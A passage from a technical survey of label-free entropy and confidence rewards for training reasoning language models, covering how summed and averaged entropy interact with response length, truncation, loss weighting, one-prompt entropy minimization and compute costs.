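These experiments tested speech recognition, not reasoning. A recording usually has one correct transcription, and the audio constrains nearly every word, while a mathematics problem allows many valid solutions and a single early choice can decide whether the answer is right. The model was also reset after every ten adaptation steps, so the experiments provide little evidence about fine-tuning one model over thousands of prompts. The results support computing both token-level terms when several samples are available and the direct loss when there is only one, but this recommendation is still a hypothesis for reasoning models.

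## How response length changes the objective

Random transcriptions of one recording are usually about the same length, so length had little effect in the speech tests. But one response to a mathematics problem can be several times longer than another, so a reward based on the sum of token entropies can give the higher reward to a different response than one based on their average.

### Sums, averages and padding

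Token entropy is never negative, so adding a token never lowers a response's total entropy. A reward of $-\sum_t H_t$ therefore penalizes length. Dividing by the number of tokens $T$ removes this penalty, because an additional token raises the average only if its entropy is above the average so far.

Suppose a model answers a problem once in 100 tokens, with 0.5 nats of entropy per token, and once in 400 tokens, with 0.2 nats per token. It could also pad the short answer with 400 tokens of near-certain filler, such as a repeated sentence, at 0.01 nats per token.

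| Response | Tokens | Total entropy (nats) | Average entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 100 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Long | 400 | 80 | 0.2 |
| Short, padded | 500 | 54 | 0.108 |

The short response scores better than the long one on total entropy but worse on average entropy per token. Padding raises the total from 50 to 54 nats but lowers the average from 0.5 to 0.108, so the padded response has the best average of the three, even though the filler adds nothing to the answer.

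The sum also does little to prevent padding. It penalizes each token by its entropy, so the 400 filler tokens add only as much penalty as eight tokens at 0.5 nats, and the padded response still ranks well above the 400-token one. A summed reward therefore discourages long, hesitant answers far more than confident rambling. Both weaknesses can appear in training. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found that a reward equal to the response's probability led to overly brief answers, while averaged entropy rewards led to repetition.

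Log-probabilities are never positive, so summing them also penalizes length. Self-certainty averages KL divergences, which are never negative, because summing them would reward length. *ERR+* (2026) rewards drops in entropy during reasoning, and a plain sum of these drops would encourage needlessly long reasoning. It divides the sum by $\log(T+1)$, arguing that dividing by $T$ would be unfair to hard problems that need long solutions. Dividing the total entropies above by $\log(T+1)$ gives 10.8 for the short response, 13.3 for the long one and 8.7 for the padded one. This ranks the short response above the long one, as the sum does, but still rewards padding.

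A reward's name doesn't reliably show whether a paper sums or averages it. Agarwal and colleagues sum both of their rewards, but He and colleagues list the same rewards with a division by length, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also train with averaged versions in *No Free Lunch*. Results for an averaged reward don't carry over to a summed one.

### When a summed reward is nearly a length penalty

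A response's total entropy is its length times its average entropy per token. If the responses to a prompt differ much more in length than in average entropy, length mostly determines how they rank by total entropy.

*SwiReasoning* (2025) reports that the reasoning model Qwen3-8B had an average token entropy of 0.213 nats on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, in the passages where it wrote ordinary tokens. At that rate, a 1,000-token response has a total entropy of 213 nats, and a 4,000-token response has 852.

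Suppose four responses have this same average and lengths of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens. Their GRPO advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. A reward equal to minus the token count would give exactly the same advantages. Real responses also differ in average entropy, so the match is never exact, but one can't assume that a summed entropy reward works by making the model more confident.

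RLOO and GRPO compute the baseline only from responses to the same prompt, so responses to a problem that needs 3,000 tokens aren't compared with responses to one that needs 300. Within a prompt, however, a careful solution can still receive a lower reward than a quick guess.

### The direct loss gives no credit for ending early

EM-FT holds the sampled response fixed, so its gradient contains no term for the tokens the model would have avoided by stopping sooner. Training can still change the length of later responses, but only by changing token probabilities, including that of the end token.

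Suppose a model repeats one filler word and ends the response with probability 0.1 at each position. Its responses average 10 tokens, counting the end token. The token entropy is 0.325 nats at every position, and the trajectory entropy is 3.25 nats.

The end token is the less likely of two options, so EM-FT lowers its probability and makes responses longer. If the probability falls to 0.05, the token entropy falls to 0.199 nats, but the average length doubles to 20 tokens and the trajectory entropy rises to 3.97 nats. Training on either summed reward instead raises the end token's probability and makes responses shorter. At a probability of 0.2, the average length is 5 tokens and the trajectory entropy is 2.50 nats, even though the token entropy has risen to 0.500 nats.

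When the rewards are averaged over tokens, EM-RL-token gives every response an advantage of zero, because every response has the same average token entropy, 0.325 nats. Averaged EM-RL-sequence favours longer responses, because the end token, the only improbable one, contributes less to their average surprisal. The average surprisal of a response of $T$ tokens is $0.105 + 2.197/T$ nats, which is 2.30 nats for one token, 0.325 for 10 and 0.127 for 100.

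| Effect on response length in this example | Summed | Averaged |
|---|---|---|
| EM-FT | Longer | Longer |
| EM-RL-token | Shorter | No change |
| EM-RL-sequence | Shorter | Longer |

The effect of EM-FT depends on the end token's starting probability. If that probability had started above one half, EM-FT would have raised it and shortened the responses. In ordinary text, the end token is usually very unlikely until the answer is complete and very likely afterwards, so EM-FT probably tends to reinforce a model's existing stopping points.

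### The inverse-length term

With a summed reward, the direct term of EM-RL-sequence averages to zero. With an averaged reward, it doesn't. Write $|y|$ for the length of response $y$. The direct term is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[-\frac{1}{|y|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = -\sum_y \frac{1}{|y|}\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\right].$$

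Because each response now has its own factor of $1/|y|$, the terms no longer cancel, and what remains is the gradient of the expected inverse length. The full gradient of the average surprisal is therefore

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{|y|}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{|y|}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] - \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\right].$$

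EM-RL-sequence computes only the first term on the right. The second term would shorten responses, since descent on it raises the expected inverse length. In the filler example, the derivative with respect to the end token's probability is 3.80 for the first term and −1.73 for the second, or 2.07 in total. Because the total is positive, descent with the full gradient would also lower the end token's probability and lengthen responses, but omitting the second term makes this effect almost twice as strong.

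Averaging also makes the two estimators disagree. In this example, the average token entropy is 0.325 nats, whereas the average surprisal has an expected value of 0.668 nats. Huang and colleagues' proof that both sums estimate the trajectory entropy relies on the tokens before a position determining whether the response reaches it. Those tokens don't determine the response's final length, so the same argument fails once each term has a factor of $1/|y|$. An averaged reward may still be worth using, but it doesn't target trajectory entropy exactly, and the choice between log-probability and token entropy now affects the objective as well as the noise.

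The inverse-length term also changes the grid cell where the gradient was zero on average, in which one samples a response and differentiates its negative log-probability. If the loss is averaged over the tokens of each response, gradient descent raises the expected inverse length. Fine-tuning a model on its own unfiltered outputs with this loss therefore shortens its responses on average, because each token in a short response has more weight than each token in a long one.

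### How the loss weights long responses

Length can affect the objective a second time when the code combines the responses in a batch. For EM-FT, this changes only how much each response counts. Agarwal and colleagues sum the token entropies within each response and average over responses, so a 400-token response contributes four times as many terms as a 100-token one. Taking the mean within each response first gives both the same total weight, so each token in the shorter response counts four times as much as each token in the longer one. Padding is harmful under this second scheme because filler tokens have almost no gradient but still increase the length by which the sum is divided. Adding 400 of them to a 100-token answer reduces the answer's gradient by a factor of five.

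Policy-gradient code has the same options. The standard form of GRPO divides each response's contribution to the loss by its length, whatever the reward. Without a baseline, this would turn a summed reward into an averaged one, since $R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ divided by $|y|$ is the update for the reward $R(y)/|y|$. With a baseline, dividing the loss by length is no longer equivalent to averaging the reward. In the first example, the summed rewards of −50 and −80 give RLOO advantages of +30 for the short response and −30 for the long one. Dividing by length gives weights of +0.30 and −0.075 on each token's log-probability. The update still favours the short response, but per token it discourages the long one only a quarter as strongly as it encourages the short one.

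Huang and colleagues avoid this by dividing by the total number of tokens in all the responses to a prompt. That factor is the same for every response in the group, so it doesn't change their relative weights. Anyone trying to reproduce a result needs to know how the reward and the loss each combine tokens.

### Five rewards compared

The most direct evidence on length comes from *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026), in which Zhang, Cheng and Chu trained models with five label-free rewards that combine uncertainty and length in different ways. Two were entropy rewards from earlier work, and three were new.

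| Reward | Formula | Effect of one more token on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Summed entropy | $-\sum_t H_t$ | Falls by the token entropy |
| Averaged entropy | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H_t$ | Rises if the token entropy is below the average |
| Summed collision entropy | $\sum_t \log \sum_v p_t(v)^2$ | Falls by the collision entropy |
| Summed collision probability | $\sum_t \sum_v p_t(v)^2$ | Rises by up to 1 |
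| Length only | $-T/T_{\max}$ | Falls by $1/T_{\max}$ |

Here $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$, and $T_{\max}$ is the maximum response length. Collision probability is the chance that two independent draws from a distribution give the same token, and collision entropy is its negative logarithm. For two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the collision entropy is 0.198 nats and the Shannon entropy is 0.325 nats. Zhang, Cheng and Chu expected collision entropy to give a weaker length penalty because very unlikely tokens contribute almost nothing to it. But they trained with GRPO, so rewards based on the two entropies affect training differently only when they rank or space the responses differently.

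When the reward sums collision probability over tokens, each nearly certain token adds almost 1. A confident model's reward is therefore close to the response length, so it encourages longer responses, unlike the length-only penalty.

The experiments used DAPO-Math-17K, a set of math problems, with 16 responses per prompt, a sampling temperature of 0.6 and no KL penalty. Responses were limited to 4K tokens, and the loss was averaged within each response. Comparison runs used the same algorithm with rewards for correct answers. The four starting models were Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-1.7B, both in "thinking" mode, in which they write a long chain of reasoning before the answer; DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the reasoning of a stronger model; and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had ordinary instruction tuning.

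Every label-free run eventually collapsed, so Zhang, Cheng and Chu stopped each run at its peak validation accuracy and tested that checkpoint. Choosing the peak requires labels, even though the reward does not. The validation set appears to have been AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition that is also one of the six test sets, so scores on that benchmark may be slightly inflated. They recorded a run as a collapse in the results if its accuracy fell from the start and never exceeded the starting model's.

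The table gives the average pass@1, the percentage of single responses with the right answer, over the six benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-1.7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.0 | 42.7 | 43.9 | 24.9 |
| Correct answers | 62.6 | 51.0 | 47.4 | 26.4 |
| Length only | 63.1 | 52.7 | 44.7 | Collapse |
| Summed entropy | 60.7 | 52.2 | 44.4 | Collapse |
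| Summed collision entropy | 59.9 | 52.1 | 44.5 | Collapse |
| Averaged entropy | 55.7 | 51.2 | 44.0 | Collapse |
| Summed collision probability | Collapse | Collapse | Collapse | Collapse |

On Qwen3-8B, a reward based only on token count did better than summed entropy and slightly better than training on correct answers. Averaging the entropy instead of summing it lowered the score by 5 points. The pattern was the same on a second training set, DeepMath, where the length-only reward scored 66.0, summed entropy 64.0 and averaged entropy 53.3.

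The result is less clear for the smaller Qwen model, where averaged entropy was only 1 point behind summed entropy. On AIME 2026, a competition held after the release of all four models, averaged entropy had the best pass@1 of any reward, 16.0 compared with 14.4 for the length-only reward. This is weak evidence because there are only 30 problems, but it doesn't fit the paper's general conclusion that penalizing length works better than penalizing uncertainty.

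The averages weight each benchmark by its number of problems, as the separate scores confirm. MATH-500 and OlympiadBench contain about three quarters of the problems and therefore carry about three quarters of the weight. The plain mean of the six scores is 30.8 for the starting Qwen3-8B, 46.0 for averaged entropy, 53.4 for summed entropy, 55.8 for training on correct answers and 57.0 for the length-only reward. The order stays the same, but the gap between the length-only reward and averaged entropy grows from 7.4 to 11.0 points.

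Zhang, Cheng and Chu also looked for a geometric difference between successful and failed runs. They sorted tokens into three groups by entropy, tracked each group's average entropy during training, and measured the volume of the region these averages covered. Qwen3-8B with the collision-probability reward covered a volume of 0.006, while Llama-3.1-8B with summed entropy covered 8.125. Successful runs stayed in a compact region between these extremes. The measurement distinguishes failures where entropy varies too little from those where it varies too much, but it doesn't explain why a length penalty should improve mathematics.

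### How much of the gain comes from finishing

A model that reaches the generation limit before answering usually gets no credit, even if its reasoning was sound. Zhang, Cheng and Chu suspected that the length-only reward did well because it taught the model to finish within 4K tokens. The starting scores support this. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored lower on average than the 1.7-billion-parameter one. It scored 67.9 on MATH-500 and 7.7 on AIME 2024 in the Kyoto tests, while *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 97.4 and 76.0 for the same model in thinking mode. *SwiReasoning*, which follows Qwen's settings, allows 32,768 tokens per response on most benchmarks and 38,912 on AIME.

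An independent test produced nearly the same results. In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B in thinking mode on MATH-500 and measured 54.8% accuracy with a limit of 2,048 tokens and 71.0% with 4,096. On 284 problems where a short attempt without thinking had not finished, 55% of the thinking responses were still incomplete at the 4,096-token limit.

Nie and colleagues split accuracy into two parts. If a fraction $F$ of responses finish within the limit, then

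$$\text{accuracy} = F\,\alpha_c + (1-F)\,\alpha_t,$$

where $\alpha_c$ is the accuracy of finished responses and $\alpha_t$ that of truncated ones. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, with a limit of 512 tokens, 37.4% of responses finished and 99.0% of those were right. The truncated responses were right 31.8% of the time, largely because the scoring took the last number in the text as the answer. The weighted total is 56.9%.

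A hypothetical model that finishes 60% of its responses, with 95% accuracy when it finishes and 25% when it doesn't, scores 67%. If training raises the finished share to 90% and changes nothing else, the score rises to 88%. Qwen3-8B's MATH-500 scores were close to these, at 67.9 before length-only training and 88.7 after. Its finished answers may not have followed the same pattern, since the problems it fails to finish are probably harder, but a gain of this size doesn't require better reasoning.

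The length-only reward is well suited to producing such a gain because every finished response is shorter than $T_{\max}$ and so always receives a higher reward than a truncated response to the same prompt. Training on correct answers also penalizes truncation, since a response without an answer earns nothing. This may be why the length-only reward, which contains no information about correctness, could match training on correct answers.

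Zhang, Cheng and Chu reran the Qwen3-8B experiment with a limit of 8K tokens in both training and testing. Collision entropy had the best average pass@1, 68.9, followed by the length-only reward at 67.8, summed entropy at 67.7 and averaged entropy at 64.8. The length-only reward lost its lead, but averaged entropy still came last. The longer limit improved the starting model's pass@5, the percentage of problems for which at least one of five responses is right.

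| Average pass@5, Qwen3-8B | 4K limit | 8K limit |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| Correct answers | 70.6 | 73.6 |
| Averaged entropy | 65.6 | 72.3 |
| Length only | 71.5 | 75.4 |

Doubling the token limit from 4K to 8K raised the starting model's score by 14.1 points, more than three quarters of the 18.1 points that length-only training had gained at 4K. At 8K, the gain from length-only training fell to 7.9 points, and the gain from averaged entropy fell from 12.2 to 4.8. On AIME 2026, the higher limit alone raised the starting model's pass@1 from 9.2 to 28.1. Most of the improvement on Qwen3-8B at 4K therefore probably comes from finishing more answers within the limit. Some of the gain that remains at 8K may have the same cause, because 8K tokens is still far below the model's recommended limit.

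Truncation can't account for everything, however. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B also had much to gain from finishing more often, since it scored 69.4 on MATH-500 in the Kyoto tests but 89.1 according to *Qwen3 Technical Report*. Yet length-only training raised its score only to 70.5 before the run collapsed. Zhang, Cheng and Chu attribute the immediate collapse of Llama-3.1-8B to weak reasoning, but that model also lacks the long thinking phase of the other three and so probably had less to gain from brevity. The comparison doesn't separate these explanations.

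Averaged entropy also does not fully separate the effect of confidence from that of response length. In the Kyoto analysis, the high-entropy tokens included "perhaps", "maybe" and "Hmm". A reward that discourages such words could shorten a chain of reasoning by removing detours, even without an explicit length penalty. Confirming this would require data on response lengths during training.

### Choosing and checking a reward

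A practitioner should first measure how often the starting model reaches the generation limit and how its accuracy changes when the limit is doubled. If the limit cuts off many responses, raising it may help more than training. If the limit reflects a real constraint on cost or delay, shorter responses are a legitimate goal, and a length penalty is a more direct way to pursue it than a summed entropy reward.

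The basic measurements during training are mean response length, the share of truncated responses, and total and average entropy. If average entropy falls as responses grow longer, that suggests padding. If total entropy falls while the average stays the same, the responses have only become shorter. The correlation between reward and length within each group of responses is also useful. When it is close to −1, the entropy reward is acting almost entirely as a length penalty. Accuracy on a labelled validation set should be reported separately for finished and truncated responses, using the decomposition of Nie and colleagues.

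None of these measurements shows what would have happened without the entropy term, so the experiment also needs a length-only control. This is a second run with the same prompts, sampling, loss and stopping rule, but with $-T/T_{\max}$ as the reward. Under GRPO, the value of $T_{\max}$ hardly matters because rescaling removes it. If the entropy reward does no better than the control at the intended limit, the experiment provides no evidence that rewarding confidence helped. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) trained without reference answers by combining a length reward with a reward for presenting the solution in the standard format. That combination suggests a further control for base models that don't yet format their answers reliably.

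The length-only reward is useful as a control but risky as a training method, because its optimum is a response that ends immediately, and only early stopping prevents training from reaching it. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) points out that a global length penalty also penalizes the intermediate steps a correct solution needs. Summed entropy penalizes these steps less when the model is nearly certain of them.

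An averaged reward suits problems that need long solutions because it puts no direct pressure on the model to be brief, provided that someone checks samples for repetition during training. If responses already finish comfortably within the token limit and shorter ones would be welcome, the summed reward is the better starting point. With log-probability as the reward, summing also follows the exact gradient of trajectory entropy, unlike averaging. In either case, the final comparison should test the starting model, the control and the trained model at both the intended token limit and a much higher one, because a gain that disappears at the higher limit came from using fewer tokens.

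## Training with the direct entropy loss

The code for EM-FT looks much like the code for supervised fine-tuning, except that the model generates its own training text and the loss contains no target tokens.

### One training step

1. Sample a response to each prompt from the current model, without tracking gradients, until the end token or the length limit.
2. Join the prompt and the response, and build a mask that keeps only the positions at which the model predicts a response token.
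3. Run the joined text through the model once, now tracking gradients, to get the logits at every position.
4. Compute the token entropy over the whole vocabulary at each kept position.
5. Sum or average the token entropies within each response, then average over the batch.
6. Backpropagate and update the weights.
7. Discard the responses and sample new ones from the updated model.

The logits at one token give the distribution for the next, so the mask is easy to misplace by one position. With a prompt of five tokens and a response of three, the mask should cover positions 5 to 7. A mask over positions 6 to 8 would leave out the distribution for the first response token and include one for the token after the end token, which the model never uses.

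For step 4, the formula $H_t = \log \sum_k e^{z_k} - \sum_j p_j z_j$ gives the entropy directly from the logits and avoids taking logarithms of tiny probabilities. The sums must run over the full vocabulary. Software for fast text generation often returns only the few highest log-probabilities, which are too few to compute the entropy and carry no gradient. A response of 4,096 tokens with a vocabulary of 150,000 has about 614 million logits, which take up 2.5 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, so long responses may have to be processed in pieces to fit in memory.

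The sampling temperature should affect only step 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 draws them with probabilities of 0.94 and 0.06. The model's own distribution still has an entropy of 0.50 nats, while the sharpened distribution has an entropy of 0.22 nats. Code that divides the logits by the temperature inside the loss minimizes the entropy of the sharpened distribution instead of the model's own.

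### Fresh, stored and greedy responses

Generating the responses once and reusing them saves sampling time. In EM-FT, a response only determines the prefixes at which the code computes entropy. The forward pass recomputes the distributions with the current weights, so the gradient at each stored prefix is still correct for that prefix. However, the model writes different text as it changes, so the stored prefixes go out of date, and the loss may keep falling on responses that the model would no longer produce.

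Stored responses affect likelihood training differently, since it raises the probability of the sampled tokens. If one token follows some prefix in 80% of the stored samples, likelihood training stops raising its probability once the model reaches 0.8. The entropy loss keeps pushing the probability of the model's most likely token towards 1.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Model Can Help Itself*, tested how much likelihood training benefits from responses generated by the updated model. Their method, SePT, samples at a temperature that starts below 1, trains on every response without checking it, and uses the updated model to generate the next batch. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SePT scored 55.0, compared with 45.5 for training on responses generated once by the starting model, but the two runs also differed in their optimization settings. In a better-matched comparison, a frozen copy of the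 starting model generated new responses in every round, and the trained model got 40.7% of single responses right on MATH-500, compared with 65.0% with SePT. These results are a reason to resample from the updated model in EM-FT too, though neither experiment used an entropy loss.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it gives the same response to a prompt until the weights change. Extra samples therefore add nothing, and the loss is never computed on prefixes that follow a less probable choice. Greedy decoding also biases the entropy estimate. In the earlier example, where A has a probability of 0.6 and leads to two equally likely tokens, the greedy response always begins with A and gives an estimate of 1.366 nats, while the trajectory entropy is 1.089 nats. Huang and colleagues list *One-shot Entropy Minimization* among the methods that use greedy responses, but that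 paper's settings include a sampling temperature of 0.5.

### One prompt and ten steps

In *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, a team at the investment firm Ubiquant applied the direct loss to a single prompt. Their loss averages token entropy over the generated tokens, excluding the prompt and padding. They report training 13,440 models to reduce the influence of chance on their conclusions.

To choose the prompt, the team sampled several responses to each candidate problem and marked each response right or wrong. If a fraction $p$ is right, the variance of the marks is $p(1-p)$, which is largest when $p$ is one half. They chose the problem with the highest variance, which the model solves about half the time. Training uses no labels, but this selection needs a reference answer for every candidate.

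The team expected such prompts to produce the largest entropy gradients, and thought prompts that the model always gets wrong had little entropy left to remove. The second assumption doesn't follow, because a model that gives a different wrong answer each time has high entropy even though its correctness has zero variance.

In one problem that met their criterion, the pressure of wind on a sail varies with the sail's area and the cube of the wind speed. The pressure on 2 square feet is 4 pounds at 8 miles per hour, and the task is to find the speed that gives 32 pounds on 4 square feet. The answer is the cube root of 2,048, about 12.7, but the dataset lists 12.8. A checker that compares the text of the answers would mark 12.7 wrong, so some of the apparent inconsistency on this problem may have come from rounding.

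Training ran for ten steps with a batch size of 64, a sampling temperature of 0.5 and a constant learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. Of the learning rates tested, this one gave the best accuracy at step 10. With one prompt, each batch presumably holds 64 responses to it, for a total of about 640 over the run.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with extra pretraining on mathematics, improved the most. Its accuracy rose from 53.0 to 78.8 on MATH-500, from 11.0 to 35.3 on Minerva Math, from 17.2 to 39.7 on OlympiadBench and from 44.1 to 70.3 on AMC23. It also rose from 1.0 to 17.4 on KK, a set of logic puzzles, and from 48.9 to 65.1 on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. Each score is an average over eight responses per problem. The mean of the six scores rose from 29.2 to 51.1, a gain of 21.9 points (misprinted as 24.9 in the paper's table).

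| Average over six benchmarks | Before | Many prompts | One prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.2 | 43.0 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3 | 41.2 | 42.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.0 | 32.1 | 33.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50.3 | 47.2 | 49.8 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 49.3 | 48.2 | 44.5 |

No other model gained more than 5.6 points. The instruction-tuned Qwen model lost half a point, and SimpleRL-Zoo, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning on correct answers, lost almost five. In a separate experiment on training order, entropy minimization after reinforcement learning steadily lowered math accuracy, while reinforcement learning after entropy minimization raised it. The direct loss therefore seems better suited to a base model than to one that has finished post-training.

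The team also compared their best model, the one-prompt model, with published models trained by reinforcement learning on correct answers. It averaged 56.0 on the four mathematics benchmarks, and the best of the others, Prime-Zero-7B, averaged 55.9. Without AMC23, Prime-Zero-7B averaged higher, at 53.6 against 51.3.

Chance makes the results hard to interpret. The team repeated their runs with 16 random seeds and found that average mathematics scores could differ by a factor of two under identical settings. Averaged over seeds, accuracy generally rose with the sampling temperature used in training, but the highest single results came at about 0.5. The team chose that temperature for their final results because its greater variance allowed higher peaks, and they describe the scores for the five models as peak performance. If the results of 16 runs follow a normal distribution, the best will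 on average be about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, or 9 points if the standard deviation is 5 points. Someone who trains a model once should therefore expect a lower score than those in the table, and needs labelled problems to recognize a good run.

The loss dropped steeply until about step 10, when the average mathematics score peaked. With further training, the loss kept falling but accuracy fell too, which the team attributes to overconfidence.

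### Whether the method reshapes or teaches

The Ubiquant team concludes that entropy minimization reshapes the model's output distribution and is not really a learning method. Its two main pieces of evidence, the decline after step 10 and a change in the model's logits, don't establish this, but the conclusion is plausible because neither the prompt nor the loss contains an answer. A model whose score on logic puzzles rises from 1.0 to 17.4 after ten steps on a problem about sails has probably not learned logic from that problem.

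In ordinary supervised learning, the loss can also improve while accuracy declines, when a model overfits its training data. The loss is then no longer a good guide to accuracy, even if earlier training steps improved accuracy.

The evidence from logits is weaker still. The team generated responses to 20 prompts with the base model, a model trained by entropy minimization, one trained by reinforcement learning, and one trained by both in that order. They pooled the logits and computed their skewness, which is higher when a distribution has a longer right tail. Entropy minimization raised the skewness, and reinforcement learning lowered it. Applying reinforcement learning after entropy minimization reduced it from 1.54 to 1.47. The team calls the rise a rightward "logits shift" and considers it beneficial because it supposedly gives the model more high-probability tokens to choose from.

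Skewness does not measure confidence, however. Doubling every logit makes a model more confident but leaves the skewness unchanged. Adding a different constant to all the logits at each position generally changes the pooled skewness, even though the softmax probabilities stay the same. Lower entropy also means fewer effective options at a position, not more. In the team's own experiment, reinforcement learning after entropy minimization lowered the skewness and raised accuracy, so a leftward shift is not always harmful.

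Models trained by entropy minimization became less accurate as the sampling temperature at test time increased, whereas models trained by reinforcement learning often became more accurate. This suggests that the direct loss leaves the good tokens with the highest probability, so greedy decoding selects them. If training only sharpened the distribution uniformly, lowering the starting model's temperature would give the same accuracy.

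For that comparison, Li and colleagues trained two models with EM-FT as an alternative to SePT and also tested the starting models over a range of temperatures. The score is the mean of pass@1, pass@8 and pass@32 over six mathematics benchmarks.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, temperature 1 | 38.2 | 31.2 |
| Starting model, best temperature | 43.7 | 32.7 |
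| EM-FT | 51.3 | 32.5 |

For the DeepSeek model, EM-FT did no better than a well-chosen temperature. For the Qwen model, temperature accounts for 5.5 of the 13.1 points gained, leaving 7.6 unexplained. Temperature rescales the logits at every position by the same factor, so it can't change which token is most likely. EM-FT can sharpen some positions more than others, and because the weights are shared, an update at one prefix can change the most likely token at another. Li and colleagues found that the most likely token changed at 7 of 240 prefixes after training with SePT, but they did not report a count for EM-FT.

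Agarwal and colleagues tested reshaping without any training. Before sampling each token, their method EM-INF takes 5 to 15 gradient steps on the logits, stopping when the entropy reaches a set minimum. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it raised the mathematics average from 40.5 to 42.0, while adjusting the temperature at each token raised it to 43.3. These gains are small, but the direct loss also improved this model little in the Ubiquant experiments.

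The claim is therefore right in the sense that the method adds no outside information, but adjusting the decoding temperature would not give the same result, at least for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

### Variations on the basic loss

Agarwal and colleagues trained on many more prompts, with a batch size of 512 and a smaller learning rate of $10^{-6}$. They also tested whether more responses per prompt or a KL penalty improves EM-FT.

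| | Mathematics average | Coding average |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.9 | 22.3 |
| One response, no penalty | 40.2 | 22.8 |
| One response, KL penalty | 39.6 | 21.0 |
| Four responses, KL penalty | 41.7 | 21.8 |

No tested setting scored best in both mathematics and coding. With the penalty, increasing the number of responses from one to four raised scores by 2.1 points in mathematics and 0.8 in coding. With one response, adding the penalty lowered scores by 0.6 points in mathematics and 1.8 in coding. The experiments did not include four responses without the penalty, which might have scored best given these results.

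The differences in mathematics scores are too small to decide between the variants. Almost all the gain from using four responses came from two of the five benchmarks, with about 18 more correct answers out of 272 on Minerva and 4 more out of 90 on AIME. Scores on MATH-500, AMC and OlympiadBench changed by about a point or less. All three variants improved on the starting model by at least 14.7 points, so using the direct loss mattered far more than either setting.

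In coding there was hardly any gain. Both runs with the penalty scored below the starting model. The run without it solved about four more of the 180 LeetCode problems than the starting model did, but about six fewer of the 511 in LiveCodeBench. Its average rose only because the two benchmarks have equal weight.

Kim and Baek (2026), in *Explain in Your Own Words*, apply the direct loss to selected tokens while training a small "student" model with help from a larger "teacher". The student writes a response, and the training loss has three terms. In the first, the teacher ranks the student's candidate tokens in the early part of the response. In the second, it corrects tokens about which the student is much less certain than the teacher. The third lowers the student's entropy at the 10% of positions where it is highest. Kim and Baek justify this term by citing the results of Agarwal and colleagues.

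They observed that uncertain tokens cluster near the start of a response, where the model's choices determine its approach. Sharpening these choices without labels could reinforce a bad approach, but here the teacher can push the student towards a better one. Across ten reasoning benchmarks, the complete method improved accuracy by up to 54.4% over the baseline student. This result comes from all three terms together, so it doesn't show that the entropy term works alone. The entropy gradient also isn't necessarily largest at the most uncertain positions, since it is zero at an exact tie between tokens.

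### What a run costs

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that EM-FT takes $1.0 \times 10^{17}$ floating-point operations and their reinforcement learning methods take $13.1 \times 10^{17}$. For a model with $P$ parameters and a response of $n$ tokens, they count $2Pn$ operations for generating the response, $2Pn$ for a forward pass through the reference model, and $6Pn$ for training on the response. EM-FT with one response and no penalty therefore takes $8Pn$ operations per prompt. The reinforcement learning methods use four responses per prompt, which take $8Pn$ to generate, $8Pn$ for the reference model and $24Pn$ for training, or $40Pn$ in total.

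EM-FT also stopped after 40 steps and the others after 100, so the formulas give a ratio of $(40 \times 100)/(8 \times 40) = 12.5$, close to the published one. But with 7 billion parameters, 4,096 tokens per response and 512 prompts per step, the same formulas give totals of about 47 and 590 in these units, roughly 45 times the published values, so the published ratio is usable but the totals are unsuitable for a compute budget.

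Most of the compute saving comes from sampling fewer responses. EM-FT uses $8Pn$ of compute per response, a fifth less than the $10Pn$ for reinforcement learning. EM-FT's best mathematics average came from sampling four responses with a KL penalty, which would take $40Pn$ per prompt, the same as reinforcement learning, so it had no compute advantage per step in that setting. The remaining factor of 2.5 depends on when each run stopped, which Agarwal and colleagues chose using accuracy on a labelled validation set.

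A one-prompt run generates about 640 responses, compared with 20,480 in 40 steps of EM-FT. Running it with 16 seeds takes 10,240 responses, half as many as the EM-FT run, not counting those needed to choose the prompt and test all 16 models.

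## Training with a confidence reward

Training with a confidence reward requires sampling several responses to each prompt, because each response's score is useful only relative to the others' scores. Code for reinforcement learning on correct answers already does this, so switching to a confidence reward mostly means replacing the reward function.

### One update, step by step

1. Sample a group of responses to each prompt from the current model.
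2. Score each response with the chosen confidence measure.
3. Apply a stop-gradient to the scores, so that the optimizer treats them as constants.
4. Subtract a baseline computed from the group's scores.
5. Update the weights to raise the log-probability of responses with positive advantages and lower that of responses with negative ones.
6. Every few updates, measure accuracy on held-out labelled problems and save the best checkpoint.

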